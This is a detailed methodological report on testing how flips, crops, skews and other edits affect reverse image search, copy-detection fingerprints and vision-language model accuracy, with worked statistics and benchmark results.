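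*Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the network more detailed guidance by recording where every pixel goes during each edit. Training can then show the network which patches of an edited copy came from which patches of the original, even after a crop and a skew. The team built a descriptor and a matcher. The descriptor makes a separate embedding for each picture, so an engine can calculate the embeddings in advance and search them quickly. It scored 72.6% on DISC21, which is only roughly comparable with SSCD's 61.5% because the two teams may have used different parts of the DISC21 queries. The matcher examines two pictures together and scored 88.7%, but it has to run again for every pair, so it is better suited to checking a shortlist than to searching millions of pictures.

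DISC21 scores can also exaggerate the advantage of training on edited copies. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, compared 21 image fingerprints on DISC21 and a collection of product photographs. On DISC21, SSCD scored 79.5% and DINOv2-S, a small version of the general-purpose encoder DINOv2, scored 44.4%. On the product photographs, the scores were much closer, at 76.3% and 70.3%. The researchers explain that the makers of DISC21 edited its queries with the same software used to make training edits for the strongest copy detectors.

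The main test applied 35 edits, including flips, crops, skews, compression and added text, to 2,000 product photographs. It then searched for the originals among 98,985 pictures. The first two columns of results show how often the original ranked first. The last column shows how often it ranked first with a score that also passed a strict threshold.

| Fingerprint | Ranked first, central crop to 70% of each side | Ranked first, all edits | Ranked first and passed threshold, all edits |
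|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 0% | 57.9% | 49.5% |
| ISCC, an international standard hash | 12% | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| DINOv2-S | 91% | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| SSCD | 98% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

All four handled compression and resizing almost perfectly, so most of the difference between them comes from geometric edits and from added or overlaid content. Fingerprint length does not explain the difference, because when Kazempourradi and colleagues reduced the DINOv2-S embedding to 256 bits, the same length as a PDQ hash, it still ranked the original first for 83.2% of the edited pictures.

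For the photograph of a dog on a lawn, the tightest permitted crop keeps 84% of each side. Based on these figures, that crop would probably prevent a match with PDQ but not with SSCD. A tester who checks only with a perceptual hash could therefore call a photograph untraceable when a search engine that uses a learned embedding would find it easily.

*MONET* (2026), an open collection of pictures for training image generators, shows the same difference in practice. Its creators first removed near-copies with pHash. They then removed another 5.22 million pictures with SSCD, which catches copies that pHash misses, including flips and large crops. SSCD also made mistakes, such as treating different pictures made from the same template as copies. Pizzi and colleagues report similar errors with separate photographs of the same landmark. They add that SSCD is less reliable when the copied picture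 fills only a small part of a collage, because a single embedding must describe the whole frame.

### Checking for flips and its cost

The simplest way to find a flipped copy is to search twice, once with the query and once with its mirror image. Mirroring a flipped copy restores the original, so even PDQ can match it. TinEye also sells MatchEngine, a service that lets companies search their own picture collections. TinEye's *What is MatchEngine?* lists flipped, cropped, rotated and warped pictures among the altered versions the service can find. But checking for horizontal flips "nearly doubles" the search time, according to *POST search*, TinEye's instructions for programmers, and the option is off by default. A search may therefore miss a flipped picture only because nobody turned on the check.

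An engine can instead store fingerprints of both versions of every picture, which avoids the second search but takes more memory and indexing time. Zhao and Ngo's method, F-SIFT, uses local features to avoid both the second search and the extra fingerprints. It checks whether the brightness changes in each patch run mainly clockwise or anticlockwise around its centre, then flips every anticlockwise patch before calculating the 128 numbers. A patch and its mirror image therefore produce nearly the same list.

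In a test on copied videos, one group contained 134 copies, 63 of them flipped. Ordinary SIFT found 77 of the 134, and F-SIFT found 117. Extracting the features took about 20% longer with F-SIFT, but the whole search took less time (1.9 seconds per frame instead of 2.8) because the program recorded which patches F-SIFT had flipped. In a true match, either all the matching patches differ in this respect or none do, so the program can quickly discard matches that break the pattern. However, the program sometimes misjudges the direction of a patch, especially one with little texture, and F-SIFT found somewhat fewer matches than SIFT in unflipped pictures.

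PDQ's software can calculate hashes for all eight combinations of flips and quarter turns. When Kazempourradi and colleagues used all eight, the share of edited pictures that PDQ detected rose from 49.5% to 54.6%, with no loss of precision. Dalins and colleagues were less positive about the extra hashes, but they were also trying to use them for crops. For cropped pictures, even the closest of the extra hashes differed from the original picture's hash by about 57 bits on average. Catching those pictures would need a threshold near 60, twice the usual one, and they warn that this would bring many more false matches and slower searches.

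### Why engines do not simply accept looser matches

With NeuralHash, false matches build up quickly once the threshold is loose enough to catch many flipped copies. The fingerprints of a flipped copy and its original differ in about 28% of their bits, so a threshold of 29% would catch roughly half of all flipped copies. For unrelated pictures, McKeown and Buchanan found an average distance of 49.7%, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. These distances roughly follow a bell curve, so about 1 unrelated picture in 3,600 would fall within the 29% threshold. A search through a million pictures would then return about 275 false matches.

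If a fingerprint wrongly matches a random pair of pictures with probability p, a search through N pictures returns N × p false matches on average. The strict threshold used by Kazempourradi and colleagues corresponds to a p of 1 in 10 million, which gives about one false match per 100 searches of their 98,985 pictures but would give 100 per search of a billion pictures. A large engine therefore needs a stricter threshold, which misses more edited copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cut p to a tenth of that value, detection fell from 71.2% to 69.7% for SSCD and from 61.2% to 57.1% for DINOv2-S. An edited photograph that still matches in a small private collection may therefore not match on an engine that covers much of the web.

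Even with a geometric check on the best candidate, a looser threshold can let through many false matches. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with DINOv2-S, accepting a match only if at least 12 SIFT keypoints lined up between the two pictures under a single geometric rule. Loosening the threshold raised detection from 60% to 79%, but the share of searches for unregistered pictures that returned a false match rose from 0.4% to 16%. Many of these false matches were near-copies, such as the same artwork on cases for different phones, which pass the check because the keypoints on the artwork line up.

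## Checking whether a search engine still finds the picture

Live search engines can cope with more cropping than the PDQ hash can. TinEye says it finds cropped and "heavily edited" copies. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021), a study of how to defeat reverse image search, describes a photograph of the politician Stacey Abrams and the activist Linda Sarsour that someone had cropped, resized and edited to add the word "Communist" to a campaign sign. Google still returned the original.

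Hao and colleagues' other example is from the 2020 US presidential election. A tweet accused ballot counters in Pennsylvania of fraud, with a picture of a worker filling in a ballot. The worker was copying out ballots too damaged for the counting machines while observers from both parties watched, but someone had cropped out the observers. When Hao and colleagues searched with the cropped picture, Google returned 160 matches and TinEye returned 4. Both sets of results included a newspaper report that explained the scene.

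The 160 matches are weaker evidence than they seem because the cropped picture had gone viral, and many of them may have been copies of the crop rather than of the wider original. A tester's new crop has no copies online, so the engine has to match it to the full picture.

### Fifty faces on four engines

Hao and colleagues also ran a larger test on TinEye, Google, Bing and Yandex. They used 50 photographs from a collection of models' faces, many of which advertisers had already spread across the web. They stretched each picture sideways by 24%, trimmed it to its original width and added noise optimised to change its perceptual hash. They checked up to 50 results per search by hand, 2,578 in total, because an automatic check might have made the same mistakes as the search engines.

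| Engine | True match in top ten, unedited | True match in top ten, edited | Irrelevant results, unedited | Irrelevant results, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinEye | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Google | 96% | 36% | 11% | 66% |
| Bing | 34% | 0% | 66% | 100% |
| Yandex | 86% | 58% | 21% | 90% |

Hao and colleagues describe the method as 100% successful on Bing, but Bing's top ten results included a match for only 17 of the 50 unedited pictures. For the other 33, the edit had no match to remove. Yandex returned, on average, nearly 15 times as many results for the edited pictures as for the unedited ones, but most were irrelevant. A tester has to look at the results, because counting them alone would suggest that the edit made the pictures easier to trace.

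These figures do not measure the effect of plain flips or crops. The test included no flips. It did include a geometric edit, a stretch in which each picture loses about 19% of its width, but Hao and colleagues did not try it on the engines without the noise. The stretch may matter a lot. In a trial with five pictures, a 10% stretch and slightly weaker noise, Google still returned a true match in the top ten for every picture. But five pictures are too few to be sure, and both the stretch and the noise changed between the two tests.

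They also tested milder edits without noise, but only against pHash on their own computers. Trimming 2.5% at the edge, rotating by about 7 degrees and stretching by 10% changed 9.5% of the hash bits on average. Their threshold for a match was 20%, so even this simple hash would have matched most of the edited pictures to the originals.

No published study seems to have tested flips, crops, skews and zooms one at a time on live engines. DomainTools' *A Brief Comparison of Reverse Image Searching Platforms* (2024) rates four engines on altered and flipped pictures, among other things, but the ratings are based on its staff's experience rather than a count. Fact-checkers also have anecdotes. Staff at Snopes, for example, could not find the source of a doctored photograph of the singers Amy Winehouse and Lana Del Rey until they flipped the picture of Del Rey. A flip can therefore defeat a live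 search, at least when combined with other changes, but how often this happens is unknown.

### Why a search returns nothing

Hunter's tests in September 2026 show that an empty result can mean little. Google Lens missed the photograph of Donetsk that Yandex found, and its response suggested that the picture might be unique or not yet widely shared. Hunter had not edited the picture, so editing cannot explain the miss. He describes each result as coming from "one engine, on one index, in one search mode".

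A search may fail because the picture is missing from the index. TinEye does not usually index pictures from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter, and it crawls stock-photo sites, Wikipedia, Flickr and NASA more often than other sites. Those collections are a good starting point for a tester who wants pictures that TinEye can find. Video frames are a poor choice. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026), a benchmark for detecting video misinformation, sent 16 frames from each video to Google Lens and found the source video only 26% of the time. Lens could match thumbnails and cover pictures, but Google does not reliably index the frames inside a video. Text searches for the people, places and events in the videos found up to 60% of the sources.

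A reverse image search may miss even a picture that has been on an ordinary web page for years. Nieuwenhuysen (2015), in *Search by image through the Internet*, searched for photographs that he had published on his university's website. TinEye found 3 of 10 and Google found 7. In a later series, Google found 15 of 25. The engines have changed too much since then for the percentages to apply today, but he also investigated misses by searching the same engine for the picture's file name or web address. In the first series, this text search found three of four photographs that Google's image search had missed, so Google had indexed those three. In the later series, text search missed the same ten photographs as image search, which suggests that Google had not indexed them.

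Diagrams and drawings are harder to find than photographs. Jones and Oyen (2022), in *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability per Reverse Image Search Engine*, searched for pictures from Wikimedia Commons on Baidu, Bing, Google and Yandex. The gap between photographs and abstract pictures reached 54% on Google and Yandex. Even for photographs, when these two engines listed pages as containing the same picture, the first result was correct about 82% of the time on Google and 83% on Yandex.

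An empty result can also come from using the wrong search mode. In Hunter's test, Lens opened on a tab called "All", with separate tabs for exact matches, visual matches and AI Mode, Google's conversational search. AI Mode confidently gave the wrong location for the Donetsk photograph. The mode can also depend on where the search starts. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Images Results With Lens To AI Mode*, the Lens button in Google's image results took a user to AI Mode in the Google app, but to AI Overviews (Google's AI-written summaries) outside it.

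Sometimes the engine searches for something other than the picture the tester uploaded. *Analysis of Reverse Image Search Engines* (2024), a comparison of six engines on 16 photographs, found that some of them crop the uploaded picture automatically. TecnoAndroid's *Google Lens e Gemini* reports that when a user selects part of a picture in Lens, Google sometimes analyses the whole picture anyway, and that adjusting the selection box can switch the user to AI Mode. It is safer to crop the file before uploading it.

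Google may also refuse to search for a face. Indicator's *How good are generalist AI tools at identifying public figures in videos* reports that Lens often returns the message "Results for people are limited". Anyone who repeated the test by Hao and colleagues on Google now might get such refusals, and would count them as successful edits if they recorded only whether a match appeared.

The remaining explanation is a failed match, where the engine has the original in its index but does not connect the edited copy with it. A search for an edited picture may return no results because its fingerprint is too different from the original's, although TinEye tells users that no results means the picture is not in its index. Very heavy zooms can also fail because they have too little detail for a fingerprint. TinEye gives this reason for some small or simple pictures in a reply on Mozilla's page of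 TinEye reviews.

A tester can rule out gaps in the index by building a private search engine and adding the original picture to it, so that any miss must be a failed match. *The Indicator Guide to building your own reverse image search engine* (Jhaveri, 2026) gives instructions. A private engine is good for comparing edits, but it cannot replace the live search.

### When a different photograph gives the answer

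Reverse image search can sometimes identify what a picture shows even when no copy of the picture is online. DomainTools ran searches on a photograph of Milan's central railway station that one of its staff had taken. TinEye found nothing, as expected for a unique picture, but Google showed an information panel about the station, and Yandex had the right location among its first few results. If the test question were "Which station is this?", TinEye's empty result would not show that the answer was hard to look up.

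*A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* (2023) tested how well three search engines identify what a picture shows. It ran 24 pictures through each engine five times. Google identified 65% correctly, Bing 55% and Yandex 50%. All three did better on photographs that nobody had uploaded before than on pictures from an earlier study, so they were evidently doing more than finding copies.

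A tester therefore needs to record both whether each search found an exact match and whether any visual match, caption or AI summary contained the answer to the test question. For the photograph of a dog on a lawn, a page of other German shepherds reveals the breed. For the street sign, another photograph of the same sign reveals the name, but photographs of similar signs with other names do not.

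### Running the check

The order of the searches matters, because an empty result means little until the tester knows that the engine can find the original.

1. Search for the unedited picture on Google, Yandex, Bing and TinEye. If none of them returns an exact match, choose another picture.
2. Make the edit and save it as a new file. Upload that file to all four engines, and open the exact-match tab where there is one.
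3. Record exact matches and visual matches separately, and note whether either kind reveals the answer.
4. Undo the flip, if there was one, and search again. Then search for parts of the edited picture, such as the main object and a distinctive piece of the background.
5. Log the date, engine, search mode, country and whether the search ran in an app or a browser. Save a screenshot of the results.

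An engine that misses the unedited picture should stay in the check, because it might still find the edited version, for instance if someone else has already posted a flipped copy. If it misses both, that isn't evidence that the edit made the picture untraceable. DomainTools also recommends using every engine, because each one finds things that the others miss. FotoForensics' *Tutorial* warns of malicious code and extreme tracking on Yandex and Baidu, which is a reason to use a separate browser there with no personal accounts open.

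For step 3, TinEye has a "Most Changed" option that lists the most heavily altered copies first, and a comparison view that switches between the query and a match. These help when a result might be a different photograph taken from the same spot. Hao and colleagues counted a true match as hidden if it fell outside the top ten, because people rarely look past the first page. That rule is too lenient here, since a program can read a long list as easily as a short one. Checking the first 50 results, as they did, is better.

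Fact-checkers use the searches in step 4 to recover sources. Snopes examined a picture of the boxers Manny Pacquiao and Muhammad Ali fighting each other. A search for the whole picture turned up a photograph of Ali in the same pose, but Snopes found the source of the Pacquiao half only by searching for that half alone. This can work because, according to DomainTools, other objects in a photograph may lead the engine to focus on the wrong subject. A tester who crops a cluttered street scene down to one shop front may therefore make the picture easier to find.

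Hao and colleagues tried a more systematic version on Google. They made eight altered copies of each of their edited faces by rotating, stretching and filtering them, searched for all eight, and moved results that appeared in several lists to the top. The share of faces with a true match in the top ten rose from 36% to 76%, so more than half of the pictures that had seemed untraceable after one search were traceable after eight. None of the eight changes was a flip. A tester who knows exactly which edits were made can do better than random changes by reversing them. If a picture was skewed and then flipped, the tester would flip it back first and then skew it the other way.

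The combinations of results have different consequences:

| Unedited picture | Edited picture | Flip undone, or parts | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not found | Not found | Not found | Nothing about the edit: the picture may not be in the index |
| Found | Found | Not needed | The edit does not hide the picture |
| Found | Not found | Found | The edit hides the picture only from a direct search |
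| Found | Not found | Not found | These engines did not trace the picture in these searches |

A picture in the third row is fine for testing a model that has no access to tools, but less suitable for one that can flip the picture back and search the web. All four rows refer to exact matches, so a picture in the last row still fails the check if a visual match reveals the answer.

It helps to end the session by searching for the unedited picture again. If the engine no longer finds it, the fault may lie with the engine or the connection, so the misses between the two searches do not count. Results can also change over a few months. *A Black Box Comparison of Machine Learning Reverse Image Search* ran its tests in July 2022 and again in October, and found that Google and Bing had improved considerably while Yandex had not changed. A check made months earlier therefore cannot support a model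 test, and the two should take place on the same day if possible.

Searching for an edited picture probably does not make it traceable. TinEye says it does not add search pictures to its index. Hao and colleagues looked for their edited faces on all four engines straight after the experiment and again three months later, and found none. Publishing the test is a bigger risk, because once the edited pictures are on a web page next to their answers, an engine can index them, and a search will then find an exact match.

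## Measuring accuracy under fixed and random edits

If a model answers correctly on 87% of edited pictures, the edits may have made the other 13% too hard to recognize, or the model may not have known those answers even from the originals. The tester can distinguish these causes by also asking about the originals, with web search switched off because the originals are easy to find online.

### From sample to score

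The tester draws pictures at random from the kind of collection the result should apply to. Saxena and colleagues drew a fifth of each of their two question sets, keeping each category's share the same as in the full set. The tester then gives the model each picture both unedited and edited, with the same question, answer options and scoring.

Testing one edit at a time shows which edit causes a loss. Testing several strengths, such as skews of 5, 10 and 20 degrees, shows whether accuracy falls steadily or drops suddenly. Combinations come next, because hiding a picture from a search engine often takes more than one edit, and results for single edits do not predict results for combinations. Suppose a skew lowers accuracy by 3 points and a crop lowers it by 4. Together they might lower it by only 4, if the skew causes errors only on pictures that the model already gets wrong after the crop.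 They could also lower it by much more than 7, if the model can recognize many pictures after either edit alone but not after both.

A small test can cover every combination. Flipping or not flipping, skewing by 0, 5 or 10 degrees, and cropping to 100%, 90% or 80% of each side gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 versions of each picture, including the original. For wider ranges, drawing a few combinations at random for each picture takes less computation.

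For N pictures with K edited copies of each, the main measures are:

accuracy before = right answers on originals ÷ N

random-edit accuracy = right answers on edited copies ÷ (N × K)

accuracy drop = accuracy before − random-edit accuracy

consistency = edited copies that get the same answer as their original ÷ (N × K)

For a single fixed edit, K is 1 and the second formula gives the accuracy after that edit. For random edits, the score is hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the range of edits and how likely each one is. For example, "crops to between 50% and 100% of each side" could mean that every size is equally likely or that most of the crops are mild. All four measures are averages, unlike worst-case accuracy, which counts a picture as correct only if the model answers correctly under every edit in the range.

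### A flip tested on 1,000 pictures

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 pictures right before a flip and 870 after it.

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 850 | 50 | 900 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 870 | 130 | 1,000 |

Accuracy fell 3 points, from 90% to 87%, because 50 pictures went from right to wrong and 20 went from wrong to right. Correctness changed on 70 pictures, or 7%, but more than half of those changes cancel out in the accuracy drop.

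If each picture has one correct answer, the table gives only a range for consistency, from 85% to 93%. The model gave the same answer both times on the 850 pictures it got right twice, and changed its answer on 70. On the remaining 80, which it got wrong both times, it may have repeated the same mistake or switched from one wrong answer to another, such as from "wolf" to "fox". If it switched on 30 of those 80, consistency is 90%.

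Another 1,000 pictures would give a slightly different drop. The usual estimate of this uncertainty, the standard error, depends mainly on the pictures that changed. With b pictures going from right to wrong and c from wrong to right, it is:

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ N) ÷ N

The standard error here is √(70 − 0.9) ÷ 1,000, or 0.83 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured drop, from about 1.4 to 4.6 points, so chance in the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain the whole drop.

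This calculation requires knowing the result for each picture in both versions. A tester with only the two totals would have to treat them as results from separate groups of pictures, which would give a standard error of 1.43 points and an interval of about 0.2 to 5.8. Some pictures are hard in any version, and comparing each picture with itself removes that variation. A tester who used different pictures for the flipped group would need nearly 3,000 in each group to match the precision of 1,000 pairs.

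Ten random crops of each of 1,000 pictures give 10,000 answers, but they provide less information than 10,000 different pictures would, because crops of the same picture tend to succeed or fail together. The tester should average the results for each picture first and calculate the interval from the 1,000 averages. Testing many edits also makes a false finding more likely. If 20 edits had no effect, about one of their 95% intervals would still exclude zero.

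### Steady answers and right answers

A model's answers can change without its accuracy dropping, for example if a flip makes 40 correct answers wrong and 40 wrong answers correct. High consistency may only mean that the edits were too mild to affect the model, as Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*.

When an edit changes the correct answer to a question, a model should change its answer too. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (2026) compares models' answers to left-right questions before and after a flip, which swaps the correct answers. Depending on the model, the answer stayed the same for 8.6% to 46% of the questions. The 46% was for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, mostly because it answered "left" both times.

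The number of edits per picture also affects how unsteady a model looks. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, measured both the share of edits that changed an answer and the share of pictures whose answer changed at least once. When they cropped or padded pictures by up to 16 pixels on each side, 7% of the edits changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer, but the answer changed at least once for 17% of the pictures. Each picture had eight such edits, so if every edit had an independent 7% chance of changing the answer, it would have changed for about 44% of the pictures. The changes must therefore cluster in a minority of pictures. Steady answers were also much more likely to be correct.

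A report that the answer changed on 17% of pictures has to include how many edits were tried on each picture, because trying more edits can raise that figure but cannot lower it.

### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

Many graded tests follow a design from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. For ImageNet-C, they applied 15 kinds of edit to ImageNet pictures at five strengths each. Most of these edits are noise, blur, weather or changes of contrast and compression, and only elastic distortion is geometric. Some edits are harder than others, so they divide a classifier's error rates by those of AlexNet, an older network:

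corruption error = classifier's error rates summed over five strengths ÷ AlexNet's error rates summed over five strengths

Over the 15 edits, ResNet-50, a more modern network, made on average 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet. A relative version of this score first subtracts each network's errors on unedited pictures, and here ResNet-50 scored 105%. It was more accurate than AlexNet on edited pictures, but the edits reduced its accuracy slightly more.

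Elastic distortion reduced AlexNet's accuracy from about 57% to 35%, a drop of 21 points, and ResNet-50's from 76% to 45%, a drop of 31. ResNet-50 is still the better choice for classifying distorted pictures, but its larger drop means this comparison doesn't show newer networks coping better with distortion itself. A test should report the accuracy before and after as well as the drop, because the drop alone makes a weak model look robust when it had little accuracy to lose.

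ImageNet-P measures how consistent a classifier's answers are. It turns each picture into a sequence of more than 30 frames that change only slightly from one to the next, for instance in rotation, tilt or scale. Hendrycks and Dietterich measure how often the classifier's answer changes between neighbouring frames. They call this the "flip probability", though it has nothing to do with mirror images. For ResNet-50 it was about 11% for changes of scale, 7% for rotation and 4% for tilt.

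Comparing a classifier's answers only between consecutive pictures in a sequence can miss a lasting error. If the classifier switches from "dog" to "wolf" halfway through and stays there, its answer changes only once in about 30 steps, though half of its answers are wrong. A tester with several edited copies of one photograph can catch such errors by comparing the answer for each copy with the answer for the original, as Hendrycks and Dietterich did for random noise.

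They also discourage training a network on the edits used in the test, and ask researchers to state whether they have done so. They allow ordinary training crops and flips, even though the crops overlap with the shifts in ImageNet-P. *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019), which reported significant gains on both benchmarks, lists its training edits alongside the test edits so readers can check for overlap. Developers of commercial models rarely provide enough information for readers to do this.

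### VLM-RobustBench

Saxena and colleagues applied the graded design to vision-language models in VLM-RobustBench. Of its 49 kinds of edit, 42 have three strengths and 7, including both flips, have only one, which makes 133 settings. The main comparison covers nine models that anyone can download, from four families: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5, Molmo2 and Gemma 3. The models answered 869 questions from MMBench, which depend heavily on the picture, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, a set of professional-level questions with ten options each.

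Depending on the model, between 64% and 91% of the 42 graded edits lowered MMBench accuracy by at most 1 percentage point at their lowest strength. The geometric and resampling edits in the table lowered accuracy much more. The table shows average drops in percentage points.

| Edit | MMBench | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Flip | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| Vertical flip | 10.3 | 4.2 |
| Upsampling, factor 3 | 15.7 | 7.1 |
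| Upsampling, factor 6 | 30.7 | 8.7 |
| Elastic distortion, strongest | 25.3 | 8.6 |

The flip changed 9.0% of MMBench answers from right to wrong and 1.9% from wrong to right. For a single model with those rates, the paired interval extends about 2 points either side of the drop in accuracy. On MMMU-Pro it extends nearly 3 points either side, so a drop of 3.6 points is only just distinguishable from zero for one model.

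Some of these losses may come from the answer key, because Saxena and colleagues scored answers about edited pictures against the key for the originals. The figure of 6.9 may include correct answers about mirrored positions that were marked wrong, as well as failures to recognise flipped pictures.

The results don't give separate averages for rotation and skew, but they do imply upper limits. Neither edit is among the five most damaging for any model on MMBench at any strength, so neither can have lowered any model's accuracy by more than 2.8 points at 5 degrees or 7.3 points at 15 degrees. At the strongest settings, a 30-degree rotation and a 25-degree skew, the average loss was smaller than the 10.3 points for a vertical flip. On MMMU-Pro, rotation is among the five most damaging edits for four models at one or more strengths, with losses of 1.5 to 3.4 points. The 10-degree skew suggested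 earlier for the street sign and the dog is probably a fairly mild edit for models like these.

Rescaling had much larger effects, which depended on whether the image was enlarged or shrunk. Upsampling by a factor of 1.5 lowered MMBench scores by about 3 points, far less than the stronger settings in the table did. Downsampling to a scale of 0.15 lowered scores by 5 to 10 points, depending on the model family. Interpolation may not explain all the loss from upsampling. Anyone repeating the test should check that the whole picture stays in view, because a sixfold zoom within the original frame leaves only 1/36 of the area visible, and a model could fail because most of the picture is missing.

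The smaller drops on MMMU-Pro do not show that the models handled edits better there, because they could often answer its questions from the text alone. Saxena and colleagues also asked every question without its picture, and found that seeing the picture raised accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. Measured against those gains, a flip removed about 15% of the picture's benefit on MMBench and about 30% on MMMU-Pro. Any test of this kind should include a run without pictures, which takes little extra work, because an edit cannot lower accuracy much on questions that hardly need the picture.

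Larger models were not reliably more robust. Saxena and colleagues measured the share of the 133 settings in which a model lost more than a tenth of its original accuracy. On MMBench, this share was 3.8% for both the smallest and the largest Qwen model, and 9.8% for the smallest InternVL model. Two Qwen models built to reason at length before answering still lost about 30 points under the strongest upsampling.

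### Visible severity is a poor guide

How bad an edit looks to a person is a poor predictor of how much it lowers accuracy. The mildest glass blur, which imitates frosted glass, lowered MMBench accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while the heaviest JPEG compression lowered it by less than 1 point for the Qwen and InternVL models. Stronger versions of the same edit did not always lower accuracy more. For the Qwen models, glass blur lowered accuracy by 7.0 points at the lowest strength, 5.6 at the middle one and 4.1 at the highest. Across all models and graded edits, the accuracy loss shrank after at least one increase in strength in 30% of cases on MMBench and 56% on MMMU-Pro.

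Saxena and colleagues argue that these reversals reflect the models' real behaviour rather than sampling variance, because they fixed every random choice in the edits. That rules out chance in the edits, but not in the selection of questions. One MMMU-Pro question accounts for almost 0.2 points, so two or three questions can reverse the order of two small losses, which could explain many of the reversals on that benchmark. Chance cannot easily explain the result for glass blur, which at its mildest setting lowered all nine models' MMBench scores by at least 5 points.

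Different edits also have no common scale of strength. The benchmark's designers set "low" at a 5-degree rotation or a faint blur, but another team could have chosen a rotation of 2 degrees or 10. Results for one edit at several strengths are therefore easier to interpret than a ranking of different edits at "low" strength. Mild settings are still worth testing, since they may also reduce accuracy.

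### Results for proprietary models

Far fewer results have been published for leading proprietary models. Rosenfeld and colleagues tested two older ones, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 pictures. Rotating a picture by 30 degrees in either direction changed 8% of each model's answers. Some questions in the set depend on orientation, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up, so not every change was a mistake.

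Jung and colleagues tested two 2026 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions with pictures. They made 15 versions of each picture, each randomly made slightly lighter or darker. The models had similar accuracy on the unedited pictures, at 93.2% for GPT-5.5 and 91.8% for Opus 4.8, but GPT-5.5 changed its answer at least once on 9.6% of the pictures and Opus 4.8 on 21.7%. These edits changed the pictures' brightness but not their geometry.

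Jung and colleagues tested small rotations, of 1.5 to 4 degrees, on medical pictures, but only with two downloadable models. They tried up to 50 rotations of each picture and found one that changed the answer on 57% of the pictures for Qwen3-VL-8B and 63% for Gemma-3-12B. A single random rotation must change the answer less often, because these figures count a picture if any of the rotations tried changed the answer.

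*How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) comes closer to testing proprietary models on geometrically edited pictures. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, described scientific figures shown alone and then as part of a full page. Most scored only 2 to 5 points lower with the full page. The figure takes up less of the picture on a full page, much as it would after zooming out, but the surrounding text can also help or distract the model.

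No 2026 study seems to report how flips, skews and crops of ordinary photographs affect the leading proprietary models, so testers have to measure this themselves. These models may also give different answers when shown the same picture twice. Testing the unedited picture as many times as the edited ones shows how much the answers vary without any edits.

### A cropping test of Meta's detector

Even a small before-and-after test can be useful. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images*, report a Reuters test of a tool, then just released as a preview, that checks whether Meta's own AI made a picture. Reuters generated 40 pictures with Muse Image, Meta's image generator, and the tool verified all of them. After Reuters cropped the pictures to roughly one third to one half of their original size, the tool verified only 18 (45%).

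The tool had verified every original, so no picture could go from wrong to right. The drop in accuracy is therefore the 22 failures among the 40 pictures, or 55 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 40 to 70. Chance cannot explain a drop that large, even in a sample this small. How much cropping the tool tolerates is less clear, because the crops covered a single range and "one half of the original size" could mean half the area or half the length of each side, which leaves only a quarter of the area.

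Meta's website said the tool could identify its pictures even after cropping. The company told Reuters that the signal should survive common edits but may be lost if someone crops a picture heavily.

This test measured watermark detection. Muse Image embeds an invisible signal called Content Seal in every picture, and the tool checks for that signal. A crop can remove too much of the signal for the tool to detect while leaving a dog in full view, so the 55-point drop does not show whether a model could still name the dog.

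## Searching for the edit that does most harm

Suppose a tester applies ten edits to every picture, and each edit makes the model fail on 10% of the pictures. Random-edit accuracy is then 90%. Worst-case accuracy, the share of pictures the model answers correctly under every edit, depends on which pictures fail. It is also 90% if the same pictures fail every time, but it is 0% if each edit causes failures on a different tenth of the pictures, because every picture then fails once.

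To measure worst-case accuracy, the tester has to search for the most harmful edit separately for each picture. Accuracy under the edit that does the most harm on average is usually higher. Saxena and colleagues found that roughly the same edits did the most damage to all the vision-language models they tested, but a model that recognizes a particular picture after heavy upsampling may still fail when that picture is flipped.

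### The worst edit as a maximum

A neural network's loss measures how badly it does on a picture. A common version is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label, which is 0.1 for a probability of 90% and 1.9 for 15%. For a picture x with the right label y, Engstrom and colleagues wrote the search for the worst rotation and shift as:

maximise L(T(x; u, v, θ), y) over all u, v and θ in the range

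Here T rotates the picture by θ degrees and shifts it by u columns and v rows, and L is the loss. Rotations were limited to 30 degrees and shifts to about 10%, as in the black-canvas test. Widening these ranges can lower worst-case accuracy but never raise it.

The edit with the highest loss does not always produce a wrong answer. For a picture of a dog, the model is right if it gives "dog" a probability of 30% and no other label more than 10%, but wrong if it gives "dog" 40% and "wolf" 50%, although the loss is higher in the first case. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu et al., 2023) avoids this problem by minimising the margin, which is the score of the right label minus the highest score of any other label. A negative margin always means a wrong answer. Someone testing a commercial chatbot usually sees neither the loss nor the margin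 and has to search using only right and wrong answers.

### Gradient, grid and random tries

Engstrom and colleagues compared three searches. The gradient search starts from a random rotation and shift, calculates how small changes to the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift would affect the loss, and adjusts all three in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It took 200 steps per picture. It needs the network's weights, which developers of commercial models rarely publish.

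A grid search needs only the model's answers. Engstrom and colleagues tried every combination of 5 horizontal shifts, 5 vertical shifts and 31 angles, for a total of 775 edits per picture. For ImageNet pictures, the angles were 2 degrees apart and the shifts 12 pixels apart, so even the full grid could miss a harmful edit between two of its points.

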